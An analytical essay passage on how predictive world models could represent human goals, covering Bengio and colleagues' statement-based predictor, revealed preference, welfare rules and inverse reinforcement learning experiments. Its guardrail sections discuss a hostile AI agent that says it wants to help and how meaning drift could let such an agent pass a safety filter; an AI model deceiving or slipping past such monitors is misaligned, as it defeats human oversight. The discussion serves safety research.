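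### A goal as a sentence that is true or false

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from a collection of statements, sentences that describe a definite property of the world. Each statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" need added context to become statements. For the second, they suggest "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

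The goal variable here is a sentence in plain English. In most earlier probabilistic models, a variable gets its meaning from examples in which the model is shown the variable's value. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio (2025) explains that here the meaning has to come from the text of the sentence. The model can then answer questions about properties it has never observed, because it has seen the same words in other sentences.

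Elsewhere, the July paper translates the same remark as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'". This is a communication act, which records that someone said something without asserting that what they said is true. The difference between the two translations matters for goals because anyone in the room could confirm that Bengio said the words, but his preference for red has to be inferred. He might have been joking or praising a friend's car.

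The training data is supposed to contain only two kinds of record. Factual records report direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Almost everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its source and date. If a woman writes "I want to lose weight", the data will record that she wrote it on a certain day, but will not record as a fact that she wants to lose weight.

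The system treats her goal as a latent variable. One part of the system, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. If the record is of someone claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. For the woman's remark, it must therefore propose that she wants to lose weight. It can also propose other explanations, and Bengio mentions the speaker's intentions as one. The rule seems to apply only if x is a statement. "Red is the best color" is not, so the Explainer would not have to propose that the speaker prefers red.

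Causal models underlie the statements. Each model is a program that specifies how every variable depends on others and on chance, including how likely a person who wants to lose weight is to say so. The prior favours simpler programs, and training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities given by combining this prior with the data.

These definitions don't require the goal variables to help explain what a person says. A program could set every sentence of the form "she wants…" to false and generate her remarks from other variables, which would be the habit reading in a new notation. Bengio and colleagues assume that the most probable causal models will usually give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say, and they present this as a premise that developers should test.

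### What the accuracy claims cover

Bengio and colleagues count a variable as observable if someone could record it directly or deduce it from such records, which excludes intentions and beliefs. They require the growing data to eventually provide as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together could. Even ideal data would therefore not change the relative odds of two causal models that agree about everything observable.

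They accept that such pairs exist. In their example, one model derives a mass in pounds from the mass in kilograms, and the other does the reverse. The tie between these two models is harmless for most purposes, unlike the tie between readings A and B of the cake-eater.

The paper argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will approach the right answer for a statement whose truth follows from the data. It claims only that the predictor will approach the right probability for an unobservable statement. For example, "the probability that she wants to lose weight, given the prior and the data, is between 0.7 and 0.8" is a mathematical claim with a definite truth value. If the predictor outputs 0.75 and its error is at most 0.02, the claim is true whether or not the woman wants to lose weight.

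The paper's standard for caution works the same way. At one setting, the predictor is overconfident if it assigns more than 0.95 to a statement whose probability given the prior and the data is below 0.9. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this probability can be wrong if the data is insufficient or the prior is bad.

They also limit their accuracy guarantees to claims with determinate truth values. They introduce this limit when discussing contested claims such as "torture is wrong", where everyone can agree that someone said it. A claim about what a person wants looks more like an ordinary factual claim, and they treat it as one in their example about Yoshua and red. But Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* denies that "Agent A has preferences R" is a fact about the world. If he is right, the guarantees cover what people say about goals but not the goals themselves.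 On the mechanism view, the guarantees do cover goals, at least for an agent with a single part that acts as its goal. The accuracy argument therefore cannot establish that goal variables have determinate content, because it presupposes that they do.

### One word in countless contexts

The strongest case for the shared-language view begins with the claim by Fornasiere and colleagues that reusing words across many contexts anchors the meanings of the variables. Bengio and colleagues list more anchors, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A sentence such as "she wants to lose weight" can name a latent variable or appear in a record of what someone said. They argue that learning one representation for both uses is the most compact solution. A variable with a divergent hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe, and it would have to explain the data better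 by enough to offset those bits.

This counts against the trivial readings of the cake-eater. People say things like "I wanted to call you, but I fell asleep." If "wants" meant "does", as on reading C, that sentence would be a contradiction, and so would every other report of someone failing to do what they wanted. On reading D, she wants nothing, so every remark she makes about her wishes would be false.

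Shared language also makes the sign flip harder to sustain. If "wants" meant "wants to avoid", the model would also have to reverse "hope", "disappointed", "bribe" and "succeed", or the sentences connecting these words would be false. If it reversed them all, it would still assign "she wants salad" a high probability in the same cases as a competent speaker would, so reading the sentence in the ordinary way would do a user no harm.

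Language may also contain the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued people must share. In ordinary text, people often judge who is being irrational. They call a purchase foolish, make excuses for a tired friend or tell a colleague that he doesn't really want the promotion. A model that predicts these comments well has learned, in some form, the assumptions behind them, without an engineer having to write them down.

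People also describe their own mistakes. The cake-eater might say the next morning, "I shouldn't have had the cake. I wanted the salad." If this statement is true, only reading A remains possible, as it did under Lewis's principle of Truthfulness.

### Speech as one more kind of behaviour

Armstrong replies that speech is behaviour too, so someone has to interpret it. *Normative assumptions*, an essay about regret, accepts that a person's answers to questions about her regrets can narrow the possible pairs of planner and reward, but only if we assume the answers are correct. A sequel with the same title treats "stated regret is accurate" as a normative assumption. On reading B, the cake-eater's regret is false, and her planner leads her to express false regrets as well as to choose salads.

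The difficulty also shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 that a woman wants to lose weight, and a 0.9 chance that she says so if she does. If she would say so with a chance of only 0.3 otherwise, her remark raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Now suppose the chance that she would say so is 0.9 either way, perhaps because everyone in her office says it in January. The calculation becomes 0.45 / 0.90, and the probability stays at 0.5.

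More remarks help only in the first case. If the remarks are independent of each other given what she wants, five of them would multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, and raise the probability above 0.99. In the second case, the probability would still be 0.5 after a thousand remarks.

The result therefore depends on how often people who don't want to lose weight say that they do. For many other claims, a model can learn such rates by checking. Bank records would show how many people say they have paid a bill when they haven't. There is no comparable record of what people want. Suppose 60 per cent of the women in the data say they want to lose weight. All of these invented accounts predict that figure:

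| Share who want to lose weight | Chance of saying so if they do | Chance of saying so if they don't | Probability that a woman who says so wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 52.5% | 30% |

More kinds of evidence can narrow this down. Suppose the model is also given who joins a gym, who orders salad, and the fact that the women fall into two groups. If the remark, joining a gym and ordering salad are independent of one another within each group, how often they occur together is generally enough to recover the size of each group and the rates of all three within it. The data doesn't determine which group is which, but the words of the remark can. This is perhaps the most precise form of the claim that many contexts fix one meaning.

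It still assumes that one hidden difference explains all three kinds of evidence, without identifying that difference. Women who want to seem disciplined might also make the remark, join a gym and order salad in company. To judge whether a woman is sincere about her weight, the model has to estimate what she wanted to achieve by mentioning it. That aim is a second goal variable, which the model must again infer from what she says and does.

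### What people would say she wants

A goal variable might keep the same meaning across all these contexts and still mean only "what she would say she wants". Bengio and colleagues regard the rule about "x is true" as a safeguard against this, because it makes the model represent the truth of a claim separately from the fact that someone made it.

For many subjects, a model can learn the difference between what is true and what people say from measurements. The paper's example is a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This conflicts with most other data, so the model can assign the claim a probability near zero and still predict that the society will repeat it. Bengio and colleagues expect the distinction to carry over to subjects where nearly all the records are speech, because new sentences are made from familiar parts. Goals are a hard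 case for that expectation, since no factual record directly reports what anyone wants.

They also argue that facts explain what people say more simply than dispositions to speak do. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of papers report about it. The difference may be much smaller for goals. Consider a woman who often says she wants to lose weight and often buys cake. She may want to lose weight and have a weakness for cake, or she may like cake and have a habit of saying that she wants to lose weight. Each account has two parts, and neither is obviously shorter. If the model learns the second account, it could use the sentence "she wants to lose weight" to represent her speaking habit, which would predict her remarks very well.

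This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. A model's answers need not reflect what it has computed internally, and training on observed data may not correct this. For example, an unlabelled pattern in the network might track the process that produces the woman's shopping choices, while the network's answer to "does she want to lose weight?" tracked what she says in conversation.

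LawZero's researchers do not claim to have solved this problem. In his talk, Bengio said that the system might have knowledge it did not state, but that users could trust what it stated with confidence. His argument for trusting those statements concerns ones that follow from the data, and statements about goals usually don't. The July paper calls its solution partial. The Explainer must put the variables it relies on into words, but Bengio and colleagues concede that other parts of the network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses. They add that such hidden knowledge would not violate their definition of caution.

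An audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, and he named the danger that the meaning of latent variables drifts. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but said he "can't completely rule out" drift. He proposed checking whether the system uses words as a normal language model would. That test could catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre. It would be much worse at catching drift towards what people say, because a normal language model has also learned from what people say, and its usage might well match the drifted variable.

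A test in the July paper is better suited to this problem. It compares the model's probabilities for the same claim in both forms, here "she wants to lose weight" and "she would say that she wants to lose weight". If the two probabilities never differed, even for people with an obvious motive to lie, the variable would probably predict only what people would say. If they did differ, the variable might still mean something other than her goal, such as what her sister would say about her.

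The drift could also affect the system's use as a guardrail. An AI agent that intends harm may say it wants to help, so a variable that tracked what the agent would say could make it look safe. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, which a predictor is unlikely to make by chance. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But a single change in the meaning of "wants" could produce many of those errors together.

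Their response is that training never rewards a change in meaning for being harmful, so any link with harm would be accidental. That is a good reply to the worry that a predictor might acquire a hidden aim, but it is less reassuring about drift towards speech, which could arise because most of the data is speech. If the ideal probabilities had the same fault, the safety theorem would not reveal it, because it uses those probabilities to measure danger.

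### Abstaining when the meaning is unclear

Bengio and colleagues say that the system should express uncertainty or abstain when a variable's meaning is only weakly anchored. They add that it should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data logically rules it out.

Suppose "she wants to lose weight" could refer either to the desire she would state or to the one that governs her shopping, and that the sentence has a probability of 0.95 on the first reading and 0.4 on the second. If the model gives the readings equal weight, the overall probability is 0.675, and a system that gives a definite answer only above 0.9 or below 0.1 would return "unknown". If the model gives the first reading 98 per cent of the weight, the overall probability is about 0.94 and the system returns "yes". Her remarks and purchases do not determine these weights, because she can have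 both desires at once and the weights concern which one the sentence refers to.

How often the system abstained on questions about goals would therefore depend on how much weight it gave each reading of the records. If it gave substantial weight to every reading that fits, it would abstain on nearly all such questions. Even records of a commuter running for a train fit the reading that he wants to miss it and is acting against his own wishes. A useful system would need a prior that gave such readings negligible weight.

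The system would then probably abstain on only a minority of goal questions. Most everyday sentences about wanting would pass the tests the paper proposes, which check whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Most failures would occur where usage is sparse or conflicting, as when a person's urges oppose their stated desires, or when people dispute whether "wants" applies to an AI agent at all. Abstaining there would be valuable, because these include some of the cases where a mistake would matter most. But a variable that consistently meant "what she would say she wants" could pass the same tests, and the system would have no reason to abstain.

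Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest barring the public from asking the system about the behaviour of agents. This restriction is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but it might also remove many questions about goals. The system's own estimates of harm would still depend on the goals it attributed to agents.

The July paper's formal rule for abstaining also concerns harm rather than meaning. The predictor always produces a number, and the guardrail around it withholds that number if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a set amount. An unclear goal can still affect the decision through that estimate. Suppose an AI agent's proposed action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm if the agent is friendly and a 20 per cent chance if it is hostile. If the model assigns the hostile reading a weight of 10 per cent,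 the overall risk is about 2.1 per cent, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action without settling what the agent wants. If the weight is 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 0.12 per cent and the action goes ahead.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. The assumption suits a guardrail that can block an action and leave things as they are, but it fits the cake-eater's assistant less well, because the cake-eater still needs dinner when the assistant cannot tell which one she wants.

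## The view that a goal variable is only a device for prediction

Instrumentalists regard a goal variable as a number that a model uses to produce forecasts, and they judge it only by how good those forecasts are. On all the views discussed so far, a goal variable should match something, such as a stored target or the ordinary meaning of "wants". Instrumentalists think there is nothing for it to match.

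Every compatible decomposition of the cake-eater yields the same policy, so a model that only has to predict her meals can use any of them. If a programmer replaced reading A, on which she wants salad, with its sign-flipped version B, on which she wants cake, the forecasts would stay the same. An instrumentalist would conclude that A and B are two ways of writing the same model, much as a map can show the same streets with north at the top or the bottom.

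One number for salad can still help forecast her meals in thousands of kitchens and restaurants, including ones the model has no record of. Instrumentalists accept that the variable is useful in this way, but deny that there is a further question of whether the number is true of her.

The view also gives a simple account of the probabilities in a world model. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident that she eats salad for her health and 30 per cent confident that she eats it for the taste, and that she would switch to a healthier soup only if she eats salad for her health. The model should then give a 70 per cent chance that she will switch, and researchers can check such forecasts on many people like her. Now suppose the model is 70 per cent confident in reading A and 30 per cent in reading B. Reversing these weights would not change any forecast. An instrumentalist takes such probabilities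 to be claims about what she will do, and so thinks the weights on A and B have no meaning.

### Revealed preference

Economists have defended a version of this view since Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*, which criticises the approach, describes it as an attempt to make economics a genuine empirical science by removing all non-empirical psychological concepts. On this approach, "she prefers salad to cake" means that she takes salad when she can have either, and a utility function only summarises many such choices.

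This differs from the use of revealed preference that leads to reading C, which treats choices as evidence of a hidden goal. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people who fail to reach a goal need not have wanted to fail. Their objection does not apply to an instrumentalist, who infers no hidden goal.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the approach against neuroeconomics, which uses evidence about the brain to test economic theories. The economist Noah Smith quotes their main argument in a post on his blog Noahpinion, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). If a new theory prompted by evidence other than choices predicts new behaviour, economists can test it by observing choices. If it doesn't, Gul and Pesendorfer consider the change vacuous. By this argument, a brain scan revealing a desire for salad would matter to economics only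 if it changed the forecast of what the cake-eater will choose.

Smith objects that economists shouldn't rule out a category of evidence in advance. His example is the standard equation for the price of an asset, p = E[mx], where m depends on investors' preferences and x on their beliefs about what the asset will pay. Economists can't tell from prices alone whether a change in m or x moved a price. But surveys of investors' expectations might help to predict price movements, and someone who used them could make money. A reviewer at Econlib (2006) agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that they come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

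These objections are more damaging to a theory of economics than to instrumentalism about world models. A world model has to predict survey answers and scan results as well as purchases, so an instrumentalist can accept any evidence that improves its forecasts. This wider evidence does not rule out any of readings A to D if each covers everything she says and does and makes no claim about her brain.

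Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics has content no procedure based on choices can reveal. If so, even economists who claim to study only choices sometimes rely on more than forecasts of those choices.

### Questions that forecasts do not answer

Instrumentalism is adequate for questions about what the cake-eater will do. It runs into difficulty with questions about what would be good for her or whether she is honest about her aims. Suppose her policy is to eat salad if there is no cake, and to tell a friend at lunch, "I wish I ate salad more often." The four readings then give these answers:

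| Question | A: wants salad | B: wants cake | C: wants exactly what she does | D: wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will she eat tonight, when she is tired? | Cake | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| What will she eat if someone hides the cake? | Salad | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| What would she choose tonight with her errors removed? | Salad | Cake | Cake | She has no errors to remove |
| Would hiding the cake tonight help or harm her? | Help | Harm | Harm | Neither |
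| Does her remark mislead her friend about what she wants? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though she has no aim in misleading anyone |

The first two rows are forecasts, so the readings agree. In the fourth row, hiding the cake raises her reward from 0 to 1 under A, lowers it from 1 to 0 under B and C, and leaves it at 0 under D.

An instrumentalist could try to replace the last three questions with forecasts. A user could ask what she would choose after a good night's sleep instead of what she would choose without her errors. The answer is "salad" under all four readings. But this substitute is only appropriate if tiredness causes her errors, and under B she errs when she is rested. A user could also ask whether she will thank the person who hid the cake. Under A, her thanks would be good evidence that hiding it helped her, but under B they could be another thing she says against her own wishes.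 Deciding which forecast stands in for which question is therefore a normative assumption.

The instrumentalist might reply that some of these questions are bad. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. It argues that these economists implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a picture it considers philosophically and psychologically problematic. If no such agent exists, the question about removing a person's errors may have no answer.

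Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, share part of this doubt. They don't think any data could show whether someone who chose cake over salad would have been happier choosing salad from the same menu. But they do think economists can compare, by measurement or by assumption, her well-being when both foods are available with her well-being when only salad is. They would therefore drop the question about removing her errors but keep the one about hiding the cake, whose answer also depends on the reading.

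People who want to influence her don't need to know whether A or B is true. A café that wants to sell more cake only needs to know when she will buy it. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Kőszegi and two co-authors analyse online intermediaries that direct shoppers towards products they are likely to buy. They find that steering based on good information about shoppers' mistakes is typically harmful to them, sometimes extremely so. The café's forecast is equally useful under A and B, but an evening discount on cake exploits a weakness under A and gives her what she wants under B.

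### Which harms a filter can define

A safety filter that uses a world model to judge whether an action would harm someone faces the same difficulty as the question about hiding the cake. An action harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the filter needs a measure of how well off she is. If that measure is how fully she gets what she wants, a filter based on A would allow an assistant to hide the cake, while one based on B or C would block the action.

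Designers can avoid the problem for some harms by specifying an event instead. A doctor can certify a death, or identify a broken arm or a burn by examination, without knowing what the person wanted. "This action will kill someone within a week" is a forecast, so readings that agree on every forecast also agree on this one.

The filter may still need a goal variable for the AI agent that proposes the action, because a hostile agent is more likely to kill someone than a friendly one. The filter uses this variable only to predict harm, which is the role instrumentalists give it. If two accounts of the agent's goals predict the same deaths and injuries, the filter can use either one.

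Specifying the event does not establish that the event is bad, and choices cannot establish it either. Kőszegi and Rabin show this with an extreme example, in which a person's utility depends on the options she had as well as on what she got. Let u(x | S) be her utility from getting x when her options were S, and suppose

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

She takes the cake whenever she can, yet she would be best off if someone imposed a painful death on her. Letting her choose between the menus {death} and {cake, death} would not reveal this, because cake would still be available to her. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest using common sense and assuming that nobody is like this. Designers could make that assumption once for everyone, which is much easier than working out each person's goals.

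Injury is less straightforward. A surgeon's incision is a wound, so a filter that blocked every action leading to a wound would block operations. The designers could make an exception when the patient has signed a consent form, since a signature is observable. But if the surgeon had pressured her into signing, the designers would want to know whether she wanted the operation, which is a question about her goal. Loss of money is similar, because a gift someone is glad to make and one a relative has talked her into can leave the same bank record. A filter restricted to death and serious unwanted injury would be fairly well defined, but it would miss most manipulation.

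### Reporting only what the readings share

For questions that do depend on goals, a model could report only the conclusions that every admissible reading supports. Economists have developed a similar rule. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008; final version 2009) takes an instrumentalist view of preferences. It treats preferences and utility as useful for organising what economists know about behaviour and for predicting choices, but it bases judgements about welfare on the choices themselves, giving preferences and utility no direct role.

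Their rule compares two options x and y across choice situations. Each situation consists of a menu X and an ancillary condition d, which is something that may affect the choice but that the person judging her welfare treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the items on the menu. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations that count. The option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, exactly when

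y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G whose menu contains both x and y.

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

The cake-eater chooses cake when tired and salad when rested. If tiredness is an ancillary condition, neither food is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Suppose the menu also includes stale bread, which she never chooses when cake or salad is available. The rule then ranks both above bread, so an assistant knows not to serve bread but does not know whether to serve cake or salad.

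The rankings can never form a circle. Suppose cake ranked above salad, salad above bread, and bread above cake. If someone offered her all three, cake would rule out salad, salad would rule out bread, and bread would rule out cake, so she could choose nothing. The proof assumes that every finite menu occurs in some situation that counts, and that she always chooses something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling her choices.

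Another of their results connects the rule to readings A and B. Suppose every menu can occur under every ancillary condition, and a person's choices under each condition maximise some utility function. Then x P* y holds exactly when all of these functions rank x above y. The cake-eater's choices maximise a function that ranks salad above cake when she is rested, and one that ranks cake above salad when she is tired. On the two foods, these functions match her goals under A and B, so the rule ranks one food above the other only when both readings do.

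The rule excludes some compatible readings. On reading E, she wants the opposite of what she does and would prefer stale bread to whatever she takes. The rule excludes E by assuming that a choice always counts in favour of the chosen option. It also excludes D, on which no food is better for her than any other. If D were admissible, the readings would not even agree that she should avoid the bread.

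#### Whether tiredness counts

The result also depends on treating tiredness as irrelevant to her welfare. Bernheim and Rangel would treat hunger, by contrast, as a state that affects how good each option is. If tiredness is like hunger, cake on a tired evening and cake on a rested evening are different options, and her choices no longer conflict. Cake is then better for her when she is tired and salad when she is rested, as on reading C.

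Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition affects only the cake-eater's experience or also the act of choosing. A car's colour affects only her experience, since a red car is just as red if an assistant chooses it for her. Tiredness is harder to classify because it may change both how the cake tastes and how she decides. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists may draw the line in different places, and say that their method works with any of these choices. Her friends could at least use it to see that they disagree about how to classify tiredness.

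Asking her to settle the matter doesn't help much. Suppose at lunch she chooses salad for the evening, but in the evening she chooses cake. Some people would trust the lunchtime choice because she is less tempted then, while others would trust the evening choice because she can then feel what the cake is worth to her. If a friend asks at lunch which choice should count, her answer is another lunchtime choice. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices about choices only add further situations to G, so they cannot produce a new ranking unless someone also decides to exclude the choices they conflict with.

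A single exception can also stop the rule from ranking two options. If she ate salad on 999 evenings and cake on one, the rule would still rank neither food above the other, whereas the noisy rationality formula with a positive β would strongly favour salad. An assistant that reported only unambiguous rankings could therefore report little about the preferences of anyone whose choices vary.

### Learning what someone's mistakes are

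Bernheim and Rangel let economists rank more of a person's options by excluding situations in which she misunderstands them. Their example is an American visitor to the UK who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. They call a choice a mistake if it was made in such a situation and conflicts with her choices in other situations. Other evidence can help identify these situations. If someone chooses differently when part of a description is in writing, and we learn that the room was dark, we have reason to discount that choice because she may not have been able to read the text.

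For the cake-eater, this helps only if tiredness stops her from understanding the menu. If she overlooks the salad when tired, economists can exclude her tired meals, and salad then ranks above cake. But if she sees both foods clearly and still chooses the cake, the definition does not count her choice as a mistake, even though reading A does. Bernheim and Rangel would then consider excluding the meal only if she had some other impairment, perhaps one that stopped her from acting on her decision.

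In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) propose inferring preferences and mistakes together. They begin with bets, where the goal is fairly obvious. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a woman can bet on heads or tails for the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance. If she wants the dollar and chooses tails, she must think the probability of tails is above 0.55, which is the gambler's fallacy of believing that tails is "due".

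That mistake can then reveal a preference that was not obvious. Suppose that after the six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. If b and h are the values of the two fruits to her and q is her probability of tails, she must think that

qb + (1 − q)h > qh + (1 − q)b, so (2q − 1)(b − h) > 0.

Since q is above 0.5, b must be greater than h, so she prefers blueberries. An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair would set q to 0.5, and the two sides would then be equal whichever fruit she preferred.

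An economist could instead suppose that she enjoys betting against recent coin flips. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and prefer the gambler's fallacy because it also explains her behaviour in other contexts. They acknowledge that choices alone don't require this conclusion. In their 2007 paper, they observe that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what makes people better off, is consistent with the assumption that people maximise utility. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with well-being in place of the goal.

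Bets are less helpful for the cake-eater. Suppose that each day at lunch someone offers her a pound if she can name what she will eat that evening, and she always says "salad" and loses. If the pound is too small to affect what she eats, she is wrong about her own future behaviour. She may underestimate, while rested, how much she will want cake when she is tired. Kőszegi and Rabin call this projection bias, and it suggests that her evening choice is better for her. Or she may want to eat salad but overestimate her self-control, which suggests that her lunchtime choice is better.

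Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the same problem with the example of a pregnant woman who expects and wants to give birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them during labour. Explaining her request by projection bias supports giving them to her, while explaining it by a self-control problem supports holding her to her earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other predictions on which the two theories differ. Testing these could show that projection bias is common, which would make it the more plausible explanation of her request. But this approach assumes that the general theory also identifies what is good for people, and no prediction can test that assumption.

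Economists can still do useful work under these assumptions. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) introduces methods that allow for the possibility that people pursue their preferences imperfectly, and argues that existing studies already show this approach is valuable. The approach's conclusions about welfare are more trustworthy when people's mistakes concern facts that can be checked, such as the odds of a coin toss or the price of a loan.

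### Accurate forecasts from a wrong model

Misspecification can also give a goal variable the wrong value in a model that forecasts well. A model is misspecified when none of the explanations it can represent is correct. In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warned that machine learning is good at improving accuracy on observed variables, but offers less guidance on whether a model infers unobserved variables correctly.

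Suppose a model is fitted to one week of data on each of 10,000 people, and explains what they do only by how much they enjoy each activity at the time. One of them is training to be an accountant and attends evening classes four nights out of five. She finds the classes dull but wants the qualification. The model has no variable for a reward that is months away, so it infers that she enjoys the classes and gives an 80 per cent chance that she will attend the next one. Its forecasts are accurate every week until her final exam in June. Data on another 10,000 people, for one week each, would not add the missing variable. After she passed the exam, an assistant that relied on the model might enrol her in another course.

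Rohin Shah notes in his introduction to the essay that short records would not be a problem for an observer who knew a person's entire policy. That observer would know that she stops attending classes once she has the qualification. An instrumentalist can therefore treat this error as a failure of prediction that the weekly forecasts had not yet exposed, and can ask for forecasts over longer periods and in changed circumstances. Such forecasts are useful to anyone who builds a world model, whatever they think goal variables mean.

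Longer records of behaviour cannot correct a wrong assumption about the planner if the model can adjust the goal to compensate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that the most common models of behaviour are far simpler than the real relationship between what people prefer and what they do. A model that assumed the cake-eater never makes mistakes could still predict all her meals by adopting reading C. But if she wants salad and gives in to the cake, that model would be wrong about whether hiding the cake helps her, even if it had predicted every meal correctly.

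## Experiments in which the true goal is known

To check whether a model is right about someone's goal, and not only her behaviour, researchers have to know the goal from another source. They can build an agent with a goal they have chosen, or ask people what an agent seems to want. Neither method is neutral between the five views, because someone has already decided what counts as the right answer.

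### Learning goals and errors together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. They were concerned about people such as a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit, because a model could predict his behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values.

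The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The program considers agents that differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how randomly they choose and how steeply they discount the future. For some of these agents, a meal d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee that this discounting will change her mind as she gets closer to a meal.

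One such agent, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1, that doughnuts are worth 10 to her and the café 18, and that the shop is 3 steps away and the café 5. At the start, the discounted value is 10/4 = 2.5 for the doughnuts and 18/6 = 3 for the café, so she heads for the café. Two steps later, it is 10/2 = 5 for the doughnuts and 18/4 = 4.5 for the café, so she goes into the shop. If the other numbers stay the same, her path makes sense only if the café is worth between 15 and 20. Below 15 she would not have set out for it, and above 20 she would have walked past the shop. The program similarly inferred that, unless Alice's choices are very random, she is Naive and slightly prefers the café.

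Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought it did. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement between the program and the people is suggestive, but the human figure had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's path in their own words, and 40 explained the path of an agent who takes a long detour to avoid the doughnut shop. The researchers sorted the explanations into four types, and for both paths the program and the people had the same top three.

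An interpretationist can regard this as close to the right test, because common sense about persons is the standard Lewis proposed. A mechanist would say it shows only that the program and the judges make similar assumptions. One such assumption in the program is that a restaurant's worth to an agent can't depend on how near she is to it, which rules out the reading on which Alice always wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that her choices can be random but never systematically perverse, which rules out the sign flip. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

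They also had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the biases from behaviour in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They programmed twelve kinds of agent to move around mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. Half of the twelve also chose with some randomness.

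The network inferred rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. The researchers then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it collected. They accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they knew the network needed some assumption about the planner. Every version assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, but this assumption doesn't rule out the sign flip.

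The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 mazes and trained the planner on those. In the other, they assumed that agents are close to optimal, so they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then fitted it to the real data. The table gives averages over the twelve agents.

| What the network assumed | True reward collected, as a share of the maximum | Correct predictions of actions in new mazes |
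|---|---|---|
| Agents are flawless | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Agents are noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Planner learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Planner learned, starting from a flawless one | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Planner learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% | 69.1% |

Without help, the network predicted actions better than every other version for all twelve agents, yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless, probably because it adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The numbers in the reward function could then encode information that only this planner could use to predict actions. Another planner that treated the same numbers as rewards would go to the wrong squares.

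An instrumentalist who cares only about forecasts would choose the last model in the table, but anyone who wants to help the agents should choose one of the others. The experiment is also a reason for caution about relying on simplicity during training, since the researchers penalised large values in the planner and the network still didn't learn the true rewards. It is weaker evidence against the simplicity view itself, because such a penalty is a crude substitute for finding the shortest program.

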